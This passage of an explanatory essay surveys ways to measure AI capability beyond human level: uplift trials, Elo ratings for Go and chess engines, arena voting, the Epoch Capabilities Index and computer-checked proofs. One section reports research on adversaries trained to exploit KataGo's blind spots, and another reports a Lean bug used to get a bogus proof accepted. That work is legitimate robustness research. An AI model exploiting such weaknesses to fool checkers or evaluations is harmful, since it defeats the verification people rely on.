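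One suggested replacement was to calibrate AI judges on tasks of known length, then have them estimate how long other tasks take. Tasks would still be measured in human hours, but without timing people on each one. Other replacements would use data on how people work with AI, and the commenter expected that many of the new measures "wouldn't be measured in human hours". For example, METR might be able to tell whether AI made researchers ten times as productive, but not whether the AI's time horizon was over 200 hours. METR's November tasks have since reached that length.

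METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of one such measure. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

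This compares two models without requiring an estimate of how long the task would take an unaided person. A computer can time the program, so the quality of the result is also easy to measure, even if it is better than any expert could achieve. But the speed-up still depends on the person's hours. If two future models could both do the whole job alone, the active human time would be close to zero with either, and the comparison would no longer show which was better.

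## Elo ratings above the best human players

Two systems that can both do a whole job without human help can still compete with each other. This is easiest in games, because the rules determine who wins, so nobody has to time a person or know the best move. The usual measure is the Elo rating, which is estimated from game results so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected scores against each other. Arpad Elo designed the system for human chess players, but the formula works just as well when no player is human.

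### From results to ratings

A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. A player's expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

where the difference is the player's rating minus the opponent's. This is the logistic curve again, with the opponent's rating in place of a question's difficulty. Each extra 400 points multiplies the odds by 10.

| Rating lead | Expected score |
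|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |
| 1,200 | 99.9% |

An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it differs from the chance of winning. A score of 64 out of 100 could come from 64 wins and 36 losses, or from 28 wins and 72 draws.

After each game, both ratings change:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

According to *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018), Elo himself used a step size, K, of 16 or 32. Suppose K is 32 and a player rated 1,600 beats one rated 2,000. The winner's expected score was 0.09, so the winner gains 29 points and the loser drops 29. If the favourite had won, the ratings would have moved by only 3 points. A player whose rating is too low keeps scoring better than expected, so the rating rises until the predictions are about right.

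As with ability estimates in item response theory, only differences matter, so a player rated 3,000 isn't twice as good as one rated 1,500.

### Measuring progress without people

Google DeepMind's Go programs show why Elo ratings are useful above human level. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Master, then beat top professionals 60–0 in online games, so more games against people could hardly have shown that another program was better.

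Games between programs can produce Elo ratings above those of the best human players. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves. After 40 days of training, it had a rating of 5,185, compared with 4,858 for Master and 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. Its 327-point lead over Master corresponds to an expected score of 87%, and it won their match 89–11.

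AlphaGo Zero's lead over AlphaGo Lee is 1,446 points, which predicts a 99.98% win rate. DeepMind also reported that an earlier version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for only three days, beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. That score shows that the winner is far stronger but not how much stronger, because any lead above about 600 points would have at least a 5% chance of producing 100 straight wins. A perfect test score has the same problem, but in games it can be solved by adding players of intermediate strength. If A scores 91% against B, and B scores 91% against C, the ratings put A 800 points above C, even though A would almost never lose to C.

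Silver and colleagues also trained a network to imitate human experts. It predicted 54% of professionals' moves, compared with 49% for a network of the same size trained by self-play. Yet the self-play program was beating the imitating one within a day of training. A test of how well each program predicted professionals' moves would therefore have ranked the weaker player higher.

### Tying machine ratings to human ones

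Elo ratings can show how much better machines are than people only if some of the machines have played people and a chain of opponents connects those machines to the rest. Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against Lee Sedol and the European champion Fan Hui in their calculation because ratings based on self-play alone were unrealistically high.

A chain like this can depend on very few games. On its own, a 4–1 result implies a lead of 241 points, while 3–2 would imply 70. One more loss could have lowered AlphaGo Lee's rating relative to people by about 170 points, along with the rating of every program tied to it.

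Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, give an unusually clear example of a long chain. They wanted to know the strength of KataGo, then the best publicly available Go program, on the scale of a website that rates professionals:

| Player | Basis for the estimate | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | Games against other professionals | 3,845 |
| ELF OpenGo, early version | Won 20–0 against four top professionals; assumed to score at least 90% against the best human | 4,245 or more |
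| ELF OpenGo, final version | 150 points stronger | 4,395 or more |
| Original KataGo, searching heavily | At least as strong as ELF OpenGo when both searched less | 4,395 or more |
| Later KataGo, no search | 1,657 points weaker than the heavily searching programs | about 2,738 |
| Later KataGo, light search | 1,762 points stronger than without search | about 4,500 |

The assumption in the second row is generous. Wang and colleagues note that a 20–0 record is compatible with a true win rate of 83%, which would be worth about 277 points instead of 400 and would lower every machine in the table by 123. Their separate check came out reasonably well. A similar version of KataGo, playing without search, ranked close to the top 100 European players on a public Go server, which fits a rating of 2,738. KataGo is therefore very probably superhuman when it searches, but "600 points above the best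 human" is only a rough figure.

The connection weakens further when people stop playing against chess programs, called engines. In De Billoëz's forum thread *Real engine ELO* (2026), the hobbyist John Kominek traces the history of an old engine rating list. Its managers lowered all the ratings several times in the 1980s, and by another 100 points in 2000, because the computers looked too strong compared with people. Today's lists rarely get such corrections. Kominek thinks serious games between people and top engines would need a sponsor with a lot of prize money.

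Without such games, the statistical method can stretch or shrink the scale. Kaufman, in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, compares two well-known engine rating lists. They agree at around 3,500, but one rates engines as strong as a good amateur 200 to 250 points higher than the other does, so the gap between a good amateur and a top engine is that much smaller on that list. Kaufman attributes the difference to the software that calculates the ratings.

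A contributor to *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems* uses a rule of thumb to convert engine ratings to human ones, multiplying by 0.7 and adding 840, so 3,800 becomes 3,500. The same contributor dismisses another conversion formula outside the range of its data, but the rule of thumb has the same weakness, because no human has a rating anywhere near 3,500 to check it against.

### Where chess engines are now

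The engine Stockfish has several ratings. These are for version 18, released in January 2026:

| Rating list | Stockfish 18 |
|---|---|
| Computer Chess Index, three time limits | 3,553 to 3,665 |
| CEGT | 3,612 |
| CCRL, Chess324 starting positions | 3,829 |
| CCRL, Fischer Random chess | 4,093 |

The figures come from the Computer Chess Index (2026), Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, and Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*. Fischer Random chess shuffles the pieces at the start. The lists differ by up to 540 points because each uses its own openings, time limits and pool of engines. Lichess, a chess site, warns users that ratings are only comparable within the same pool of players.

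Even the top-ranked engine differs between lists. The engine Reckless trails Stockfish by 7 points on the Chess324 list but leads it by 8 in Fischer Random. Stockfish's developers have since released version 19, which they say is up to 44 points stronger than version 18.

The best human chess players have ratings of around 2,800. Taken literally, an engine's 800-point lead over a person means that the person would score about 1% against it. In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11 would play evenly with the world champion if it had a thousandth of the champion's thinking time, but the estimate did not come from a match.

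### Perfect play and the problem of draws

The Elo formula has no maximum rating, but there is a limit to how well a game can be played. A perfect player never turns a winning position into a draw or a drawn one into a loss. The more often other players could avoid losing to a perfect player, the smaller its lead in rating would be.

Suppose an engine can force a draw in some share of its games, whoever the opponent is. Even an opponent that won all the other games could only get so far ahead:

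| Share of forced draws | Opponent's best possible score | Largest possible lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | no limit |
| 50% | 75% | 191 points |
| 70% | 65% | 108 points |
| 90% | 55% | 35 points |
| 98% | 51% | 7 points |

Top engines already draw most of their games from ordinary openings. In Schröder's *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, Stockfish 18 and Reckless drew 2,114 of 3,000 games, and Stockfish led by 32 Elo points. If Reckless drew just as often against a perfect player and lost every other game, it would trail by only about 106 points. The real gap could be larger, because a perfect player might win many of the games that Stockfish drew.

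Kominek's experiment gives a rough idea of the limit on Elo ratings. He let different versions of Stockfish search more and more positions per move. The ratings of versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off at around 3,600, and he found that these versions could always draw a certain share of the games. The ratings of versions 10 and 11 passed 4,000 and were still rising.

This doesn't mean that the older versions were stronger. Kominek says version 15.1 would crush version 10 in a direct match. At the highest search levels, each version had played only against itself, and the older engines kept exploiting their own mistakes, which stretched their part of the scale. The 3,600 figure is therefore the rating at which differences faded in one hobbyist's experiment, and it doesn't establish the rating of perfect play.

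Progress on ordinary rating lists has slowed. On the Computer Chess Index, Stockfish gained between 137 and 197 points from version 10 to version 12, which took less than two years. It gained between 20 and 44 points from version 16 to version 18, which took more than two and a half years. Engines may be getting close to perfect play, or they may still be improving in ways that ordinary openings rarely reveal.

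To keep telling engines apart, contest organisers start games from positions that favour one side. Each engine plays each opening twice, once from either side. If the opening is too balanced, both games are drawn. If it is too unbalanced, the engine with the better side wins each game, which also ties the pair. The African Chess Confederation calls such an opening "busted". The best openings are in between, where the stronger engine can win from the better side and still draw from the worse one.

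Sadler reports in *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal* that the openings became more unbalanced during the 2020–21 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). Stockfish and Leela had five wins each after 70 games. In the last 30 games, Stockfish won nine and Leela won three. According to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, the share of draws in the finals Stockfish won fell from 81% in early 2019 to 36% in 2026. Stockfish won the 2026 final 59–41, which corresponds to a lead of 63 Elo points.

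Testers can also score the two games from each opening as one result. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) covers 500 games between a new version of Stockfish and version 15. The new version won 223 games, lost 43 and drew 234, a lead of 131 Elo points. The same games counted as 250 pairs give 182 wins, 5 losses and 63 ties, a lead of 307 points. Both figures are correct, but the first measures results in single games and the second measures results in pairs, and neither is a fixed amount of chess skill.

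Go mostly avoids draws, because the second player usually gets compensation that includes half a point. Elo ratings in Go still have a limit, however. Between two perfect players, the same colour would win every game, so each player would score 50% if they played each colour equally often.

### Rock, paper, scissors

Giving each player a single rating also assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C. Balduzzi and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to show what happens when it isn't. Suppose one player always chooses rock, another paper and a third scissors. Each beats one opponent and loses to the other, so all three get the same rating. The formula then gives each player a 50% chance of winning every match, even though each result is certain.

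The ratings also depend on who else is in the pool. Suppose two more players join, both of whom always choose scissors. Everyone plays everyone else once:

| Player | Score from 4 games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 3 | +158 |
| Each of the three scissors players | 2 | 0 |
| Paper | 1 | −158 |

Rock now leads paper by 316 points, so the formula gives rock an expected score of 86% against paper, but paper wins every time. Rock hasn't improved; there are just more players for it to beat.

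Balduzzi and colleagues found a similar cycle among real Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games, the second version beat a program called Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Their extended version of Elo gives each player two extra numbers for how its style interacts with other styles, and predicted all three favourites correctly.

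They also proposed to stop copies from distorting the ratings by weighting opponents according to the best mixed strategy for choosing which player to enter in a match. In the example, rock and paper would each get a third of the weight, and the three scissors players would share the remaining third. When they applied this method to scores on Atari video games, people tied with the best programs of 2018, so whether machines had passed human level depended on the weighting.

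Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes real games as a mixture of transitive and cyclic parts. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games are transitive but break Elo's stricter assumption that rating gaps add up. If A is a 10 to 1 favorite over B, and B is a 10 to 1 favorite over C, the formula requires A to be a 100 to 1 favorite over C. If those odds are wrong, ratings could still rank systems in the right order, but long chains like the one for KataGo would be less reliable.

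### A weak player that beats KataGo

Some researchers have argued that Go becomes more transitive as players get stronger, so cycles shouldn't matter much among the strongest players. Wang and colleagues tested this by training programs solely to beat KataGo. These adversaries could make only legal moves, but during training they could query KataGo's network for its move in any position.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to end the game too early. A simple rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this completely. The researchers then trained another adversary against the protected version. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays at 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before.

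This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo playing at a strength well above any human's. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour per move on good home hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

But the adversary is bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It played over 2,300 games on a public server and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The results therefore form a circle: KataGo beats professionals, who beat novices, who beat the adversary, which beats KataGo.

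Taken alone, the adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo implies a lead of 623 Elo points. Since KataGo's estimated rating is at least 4,500, the adversary's would be above 5,100, more than 1,200 points higher than the best human's. Games against ordinary players would give it a rating thousands of points lower, so no single rating could predict both sets of results.

A Go expert on the team learned to exploit this weakness from the adversary's games, and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer assistance. The expert won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

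KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with these rings. The original adversary won 0 of 50 games against a new version of KataGo that searched only a little. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against that version when it searched enough to play at a superhuman level.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

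| Defence | Result against a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|
| Train on hand-made examples of the attack | Adversary won 56% against a May 2024 version of KataGo, even with very deep search |
| Alternate nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it | Adversary won 81% at a superhuman level of search |
| Replace KataGo's type of neural network with a different one | Ring attacks still worked |

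The defences worked well against the attacks they had been trained on. They also made new attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched deeply. In the nine-round experiment, the best win rate for an attack against very deep search was 42%. But Tseng and colleagues could still train an adversary to beat each version with much less computing power than the defence had taken. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring, which people can easily learn to defend against.

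KataGo's high rating still accurately predicts its results against the sort of opponents it usually meets, but it doesn't show how KataGo will do against an opponent that is looking for its weaknesses. That needs a separate measure, such as how much computing power it takes to train an adversary that beats KataGo in most games. Like the rating, this measure has no human ceiling.

### When people choose the winner

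Chatbot arenas use the same mathematics as chess ratings to turn people's votes into ratings of language models. A person types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the person votes for the better answer. The ratings have no maximum, and new models can always join, so an arena may look as open-ended as a chess rating list.

Checkmate doesn't depend on anyone understanding the position, but in an arena where people vote on models' answers, the better answer wins reliably only if voters can tell it is better. Voters can therefore impose a human ceiling, which limits ratings in the same way as forced draws in chess. Suppose model A gives better answers than model B on every request, but voters notice the difference only 10% of the time and otherwise choose at random. A wins 55% of the votes, for a lead of about 35 Elo points. If A improves further in ways voters can't see, its lead stays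 the same.

Voters can also prefer an answer for the wrong reason. In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, where people also chose between two conversation partners, adding a persona to GPT-4.5's prompt about doubled its win rate. That equals a difference of 273 Elo points between the same model with and without the persona. Arena voters are looking for a good answer rather than a human one, so the size of the effect may be quite different there, but a rating based on votes can clearly change a lot without any change in ability.

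This ceiling can be higher than human performance because people can often recognise a good result that they couldn't have produced, as when a program runs correctly or a proof passes a computer check. Expert voters would also help, up to the limit of their expertise. Voters may stop being useful much sooner on subtle questions of strategy or research direction, where people can't easily check the answer. Arena ratings are still a reasonable measure of which model people like to use, which is what many companies want to know.

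Language models can also play games in which a program decides the winner. The win rates in Verma and colleagues' tests with generated games can be converted to Elo ratings. If every game a model didn't win counts as a loss, the reasoning models were roughly 100 to 140 points behind their self-play-trained opponents, and the other models were 400 to 450 points behind. No voter had to understand the play, so this kind of comparison could continue well past human level. The models would eventually need stronger opponents, most obviously other language models.

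## Capability indices that combine many benchmarks

Language models seldom play each other at games, but developers test them on dozens of benchmarks. The mathematics of Elo ratings can combine those results into a capability index, which gives each model a single ability score. A benchmark takes the place of an opponent, and a model's score on it counts like a series of wins and losses. Each benchmark separates models over a limited range of ability and then saturates, but a series of easier and harder ones can cover a much longer range.

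### Joining short scales into a long one

Suppose three models take three benchmarks:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 50% | 12% | 0% |
| Middle model | 98% | 88% | 12% |
| Strong model | 100% | 100% | 88% |

On every benchmark, at least one of the two models scores close to 0% or 100%, so the results show that the strong model is better than the weak one, but not by how much. If 0% means anything below half a percent, the results are consistent with any gap in ability above about 7 points.

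The middle model makes it possible to place the weak and strong models on the same scale. If every benchmark follows a logistic curve with a slope of 1, a score of 12% means that a model's ability is 2 points below the benchmark's difficulty, and 88% means 2 points above. The weak model's ability is set at 0. It scored 50% on the easy benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 0. The medium benchmark is therefore at 2 and the middle model at 4. By the same reasoning, the hard benchmark is at 6 and the strong model at 8.

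An error in a linking score affects every estimate that relies on that link. If the middle model's developer had trained it on questions like those in the hard benchmark, its score there might have been 20% instead of 12%. The hard benchmark would then seem easier, and the strong model's estimated ability would drop from 8 to 7.4. When many models link the same two benchmarks, an error in one score changes the estimates less.

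### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies this method to 41 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the approach, which uses the logistic curve of item response theory but treats each benchmark as a single item. Each benchmark has a slope and a difficulty. The difficulty is the capability at which a model should score 50%.

Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks, ARC-AGI and WeirdML (a set of unusual machine learning problems), which both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from a score of 20% to 80%. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so the same improvement takes about 35 points. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near that difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

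The ECI method estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores, not release dates, companies or computing power. Barry explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the current version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. It produces a range of plausible values for each model and uses their average as the model's ECI.

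The benchmark scores don't determine a zero or a unit for the ECI, so Epoch AI arbitrarily sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Gregory Lewis notes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that GPT-5 originally scored 2.7. Ratios of ECI scores are therefore meaningless, as are ratios of IQ scores or Elo ratings.

A model's ECI can also shift slightly when new models or results come in, unlike METR's time horizons and the ADeLe ability scores.

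### Leading scores and the 2024 acceleration

Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the lead with a score of 166. Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 162. Gaps this small may not mean much, because the scores are uncertain. In Epoch AI's table of scores up to the summer of 2026, Claude Fable 5 has an ECI of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8.

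The first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Since then, the highest ECI has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Many people take this as evidence that AI progress has more than doubled in speed.

In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist breaks the trend down by company. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, so the second acceleration might be Anthropic getting the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year later, though the index can't show the cause.

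### Anthropic's index and METR's

Anthropic (2026) introduced its own version of ECI in April, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The index, now called AECI, uses Epoch AI's method but adds internal benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of that part of the card, reports that AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect these benchmarks to Epoch AI's public data, so a score of 160 on one index isn't equivalent to 160 on the other.

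Anthropic looks for acceleration by splitting its trend at a chosen model, fitting a straight line to each part and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. METR used AECI for the same purpose in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's main estimate, as given in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

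Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this figure may be lower because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other companies tune their models more heavily to benchmarks.

A doubled rate of progress is also hard to distinguish from a single jump. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend line for its earlier models, which rose 13.6 points a year. That is a one-time gain equal to about five months of progress at the earlier rate. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days later, was only 1 point above the same line.

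In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the public models alone could fit a single jump, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. On that reading, progress sped up, but by less than METR's main estimate.

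METR has its own index, MCI, which Kinniment and colleagues include in the November update alongside the new time horizons. The update covers public models and focuses on abilities relevant to AI research, so it can't confirm a trend that depends on Anthropic's unreleased models.

### No maximum score, but a constant need for harder tests

ECI has no maximum, and its calculation uses no human scores. It can keep rising past human level as long as someone keeps adding benchmarks that the best models fail.

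The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would soon stop working without new benchmarks. On Epoch AI's curves, a model with an ECI of 166 should score about 99% on ARC-AGI, and another 10 ECI points would add only 1 percentage point. WeirdML would still be useful at that level, since the same gain would raise the expected score from 84% to 92%. Epoch AI also requires at least four of a model's results to be between 10% and 90%, so a model that scored above 90% on every benchmark would not get an ECI.

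Anthropic has already encountered a milder form of this problem. Most of the benchmarks in its index were below Mythos Preview's level, which made the model's score more uncertain.

Capability indices still depend on people, who write most of the harder tests and check the answers. Ratings with no upper limit can't easily replace these tests, because the method for combining results requires scores between 0 and 1. Epoch AI leaves out Elo-style leaderboards for this reason, though a win rate against a fixed opponent would fall within that range.

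### Order and spacing

Lewis accepts that benchmark results put models in roughly the right order. He objects to treating the distances between models as amounts of capability, because those distances depend on the curve that turns scores into points.

On the logistic curve, going from 88% to 99% takes about 1.3 times as much improvement as going from 50% to 88%. On a curve based on the normal distribution, which has almost the same shape, the two steps are about equal. Lewis considers the choice of curve fairly minor because it wouldn't change the overall picture much.

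He worries more about the assumption that all benchmark curves have the same shape and differ only in position and slope. It lets the method distinguish a fast-improving model from a benchmark that has become easier to improve on. If each benchmark could have its own shape, the data would determine only the order of the models, and any stretching of the scale that kept that order would fit equally well.

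How fast progress seems to be then depends on the scale. Epoch AI noted that when ECI launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that rule always held, the leading models of three successive Junes would compare as follows, with horizons as multiples of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's:

| Leading model | ECI | Gain in ECI | Implied horizon | Gain in horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
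| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 130.0 | – | 1 | – |
| o3-pro (2025) | 147.5 | 17.5 | 11 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 162.5 | 15.0 | 90 | 79 |

Both columns describe the same models in the same order. On ECI, progress was about equally fast in both years, but measured in hours, the second year brought nearly eight times as much progress as the first.

Any claim from an index that progress doubled in speed depends on each point representing the same amount of capability. If an index goes from gaining 14 points a year to gaining 28, but each point in the upper part of the scale represents half as much capability, the real speed hasn't changed.

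Epoch AI answers that its scale is linear in theory, so a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on it. Other quantities, such as time horizons, don't have to be linear in ECI. This answer is consistent, but it relies on the shared curve that Lewis disputes.

### One number for every model

An index with one score per model also assumes that models differ mainly along a single dimension. Epoch AI calculates separate scores for particular fields, and these rank the leaders differently. GPT-6 Astra has a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. If the 41 benchmarks included more software tests, Fable 5.1 might lead the general index as well.

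Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. An ability profile would show that strength.

Lewis thinks one dimension works fairly well for language models because they resemble one another, just as a single IQ score works fairly well for people because human brains are alike. A single score would work much less well for people taking AI benchmarks or models taking IQ tests. He compares this to a bat scientist finding that humans have astonishing vision but atrocious biosonar. The index therefore doesn't need a human ceiling, but it also has no clear point at which a model passes human level. A future system built very differently from today's models might be as hard to place on the index as a human is.

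### Benchmarks chosen because models fail them

Benchmark designers want tests that are difficult for today's best models, and Epoch AI prefers benchmarks that aren't yet saturated. Both preferences are sensible, but they can bias the index.

Suppose models A and B are equally capable and each solves a random half of 1,000 questions. A designer who wants a hard test keeps only the 500 that A failed. A now scores 0%, while B still scores about 50%. If B came out a few months after A, the gap would look like a large advance. Real models tend to fail the same questions, so the gap would usually be smaller.

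The selection of benchmarks can also tilt the index toward certain abilities. Suppose models improve by 10 points a year in reasoning and 2 points a year in everything else. An index that weights the two equally rises by 6 points a year. If new benchmarks raise the weight on reasoning to 90%, the index rises by 9.2 points a year, even though models aren't improving any faster in either area.

Lewis suspects that something like this contributed to the 2024 acceleration. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as a large number of new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. The newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as those from before 2024, as he would expect if the index had tilted toward the new models' strengths, but he calls the evidence far from conclusive.

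### Comparisons that don't depend on the spacing

Some comparisons of speed depend only on the order of the models' scores. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI went from 150 with GPT-5 to about 162 with GPT-5.5 Pro in eight and a half months. Anthropic covered almost the same range in six and a half months, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5. Stretching the scale would change the size of the gap between scores but not the two times, so Anthropic would still be faster over that range.

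This supports nostalgebraist's claim that Anthropic is now improving faster than OpenAI, although the times are approximate because each score is uncertain. It can't show whether either company is improving faster than it used to, because a company's earlier and later progress cover different parts of the scale.

### Predicting other results

A better argument for the spacing is that ECI predicts results on tests outside the index. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Alexander Barry, a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch AI, used AECI scores to predict the horizons of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. The rule of one doubling per 5 points allows a simple check against horizons that METR has measured:

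| Models compared | Gain in ECI | Predicted growth in horizon | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.6 | 8.7 times | 17 times |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | 5.3 | 2.1 times | 2.0 times |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 2.9 | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 times | 1.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 times | 2.5 times |

The predictions are within a factor of two, which is quite good given the uncertainty in both measures. The last row is the fairest test, because Opus 4.6 came out after Epoch AI had launched the index. If the scores only ranked models, they couldn't have predicted the size of that gain.

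Lewis replies that METR's task suite also joins short, simple tasks to longer ones that need more reasoning, so both measures could bend at the same point for the same reason. Their agreement would then show that they share a distortion. The match is also between ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon, and nobody has shown that either one rises in equal steps with general capability.

Predictions are also much less accurate outside benchmarks. Naam estimated far shorter horizons from companies' internal work than those inferred from ECI, though his method may explain some of the gap.

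### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The two sides disagree partly about what the scale is for. Someone who wants to forecast benchmark results can accept ECI's spacing as long as the forecasts stay accurate. If a series of new models all scored higher than predicted, or all scored lower, that would be good evidence against the spacing.

The dispute over 2024 is easier to test than the general one. If the tilt in the benchmarks caused the acceleration, the acceleration should shrink or disappear on a fixed set of tests with similar slopes. WeirdML is the closest available match, and it shows no acceleration. But Epoch AI points out that WeirdML gives models no outside tools, a setting that recent training hasn't focused on, and that it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. A real acceleration could therefore not show up there.

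A measure that doesn't use benchmarks would also help. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares Anthropic's ECI trend with its pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss is often expressed as perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if choosing among eight equally likely options.

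Loss doesn't depend on questions chosen because models get them wrong, and it needs no human baseline. However, it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that produces reasoning models, so a steady trend in loss wouldn't show that the 2024 acceleration was an illusion. Lewis compares loss to human reaction time, which has a natural unit and is related to intelligence, but someone who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as clever.

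His broader objection would remain even if every benchmark had the same slope. Each step on the index would then multiply the odds of answering any benchmark question correctly by the same factor, but equal steps still might not be equal gains in capability. He suggests that a true scale may require a theory that does for intelligence what thermodynamics did for temperature. Until then, he thinks money may be the least bad measure.

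## Open problems, records and forecasts as yardsticks

A capability index needs increasingly hard tests, and people usually have to write them and know the answers. Mathematics and world events provide questions that nobody can answer yet, and scoring the answers requires no human baseline or judge. A computer can check a proof that no mathematician would have found, and an election forecast can be compared with the result, however clever the forecaster was.

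### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, took months to verify.

The alternative is to formalize the proof by writing it in a language such as Lean, where every step must follow by fixed rules from axioms or earlier results. A program then checks each step. The check doesn't require understanding the proof, so it works even when the argument is very long or strange. In August 2026, Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in about eleven days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the result relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and never uses "sorry", the word that marks a step as unproved.

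A program that checks proofs can have bugs. The security firm Trail of Bits used a bug in Lean to get a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem accepted, and the proof was short enough to fit in a screenshot (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). Lean's developers have fixed the bug, and anyone can recheck an older proof with the corrected version.

A formal statement can also differ from the one mathematicians care about, so people still have to check it, as *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. For example, one could claim that for every size of puzzle, some program solves all puzzles of that size quickly. This is trivially true, because the program could store the answers. The interesting claim is that one program is fast at every size. Lean would accept a valid proof of either claim. But the statement is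 usually far shorter than the proof, so checking it takes much less work than checking the proof would.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

One 2026 case concerns 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. The input is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The problem is to find out whether any assignment of values satisfies every condition. Trying the assignments one by one takes up to 2^n attempts, which is about a million billion for 50 variables.

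In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It holds that for some number c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. If c were 0.1, every ten extra variables would double this minimum. Researchers relied on the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard.

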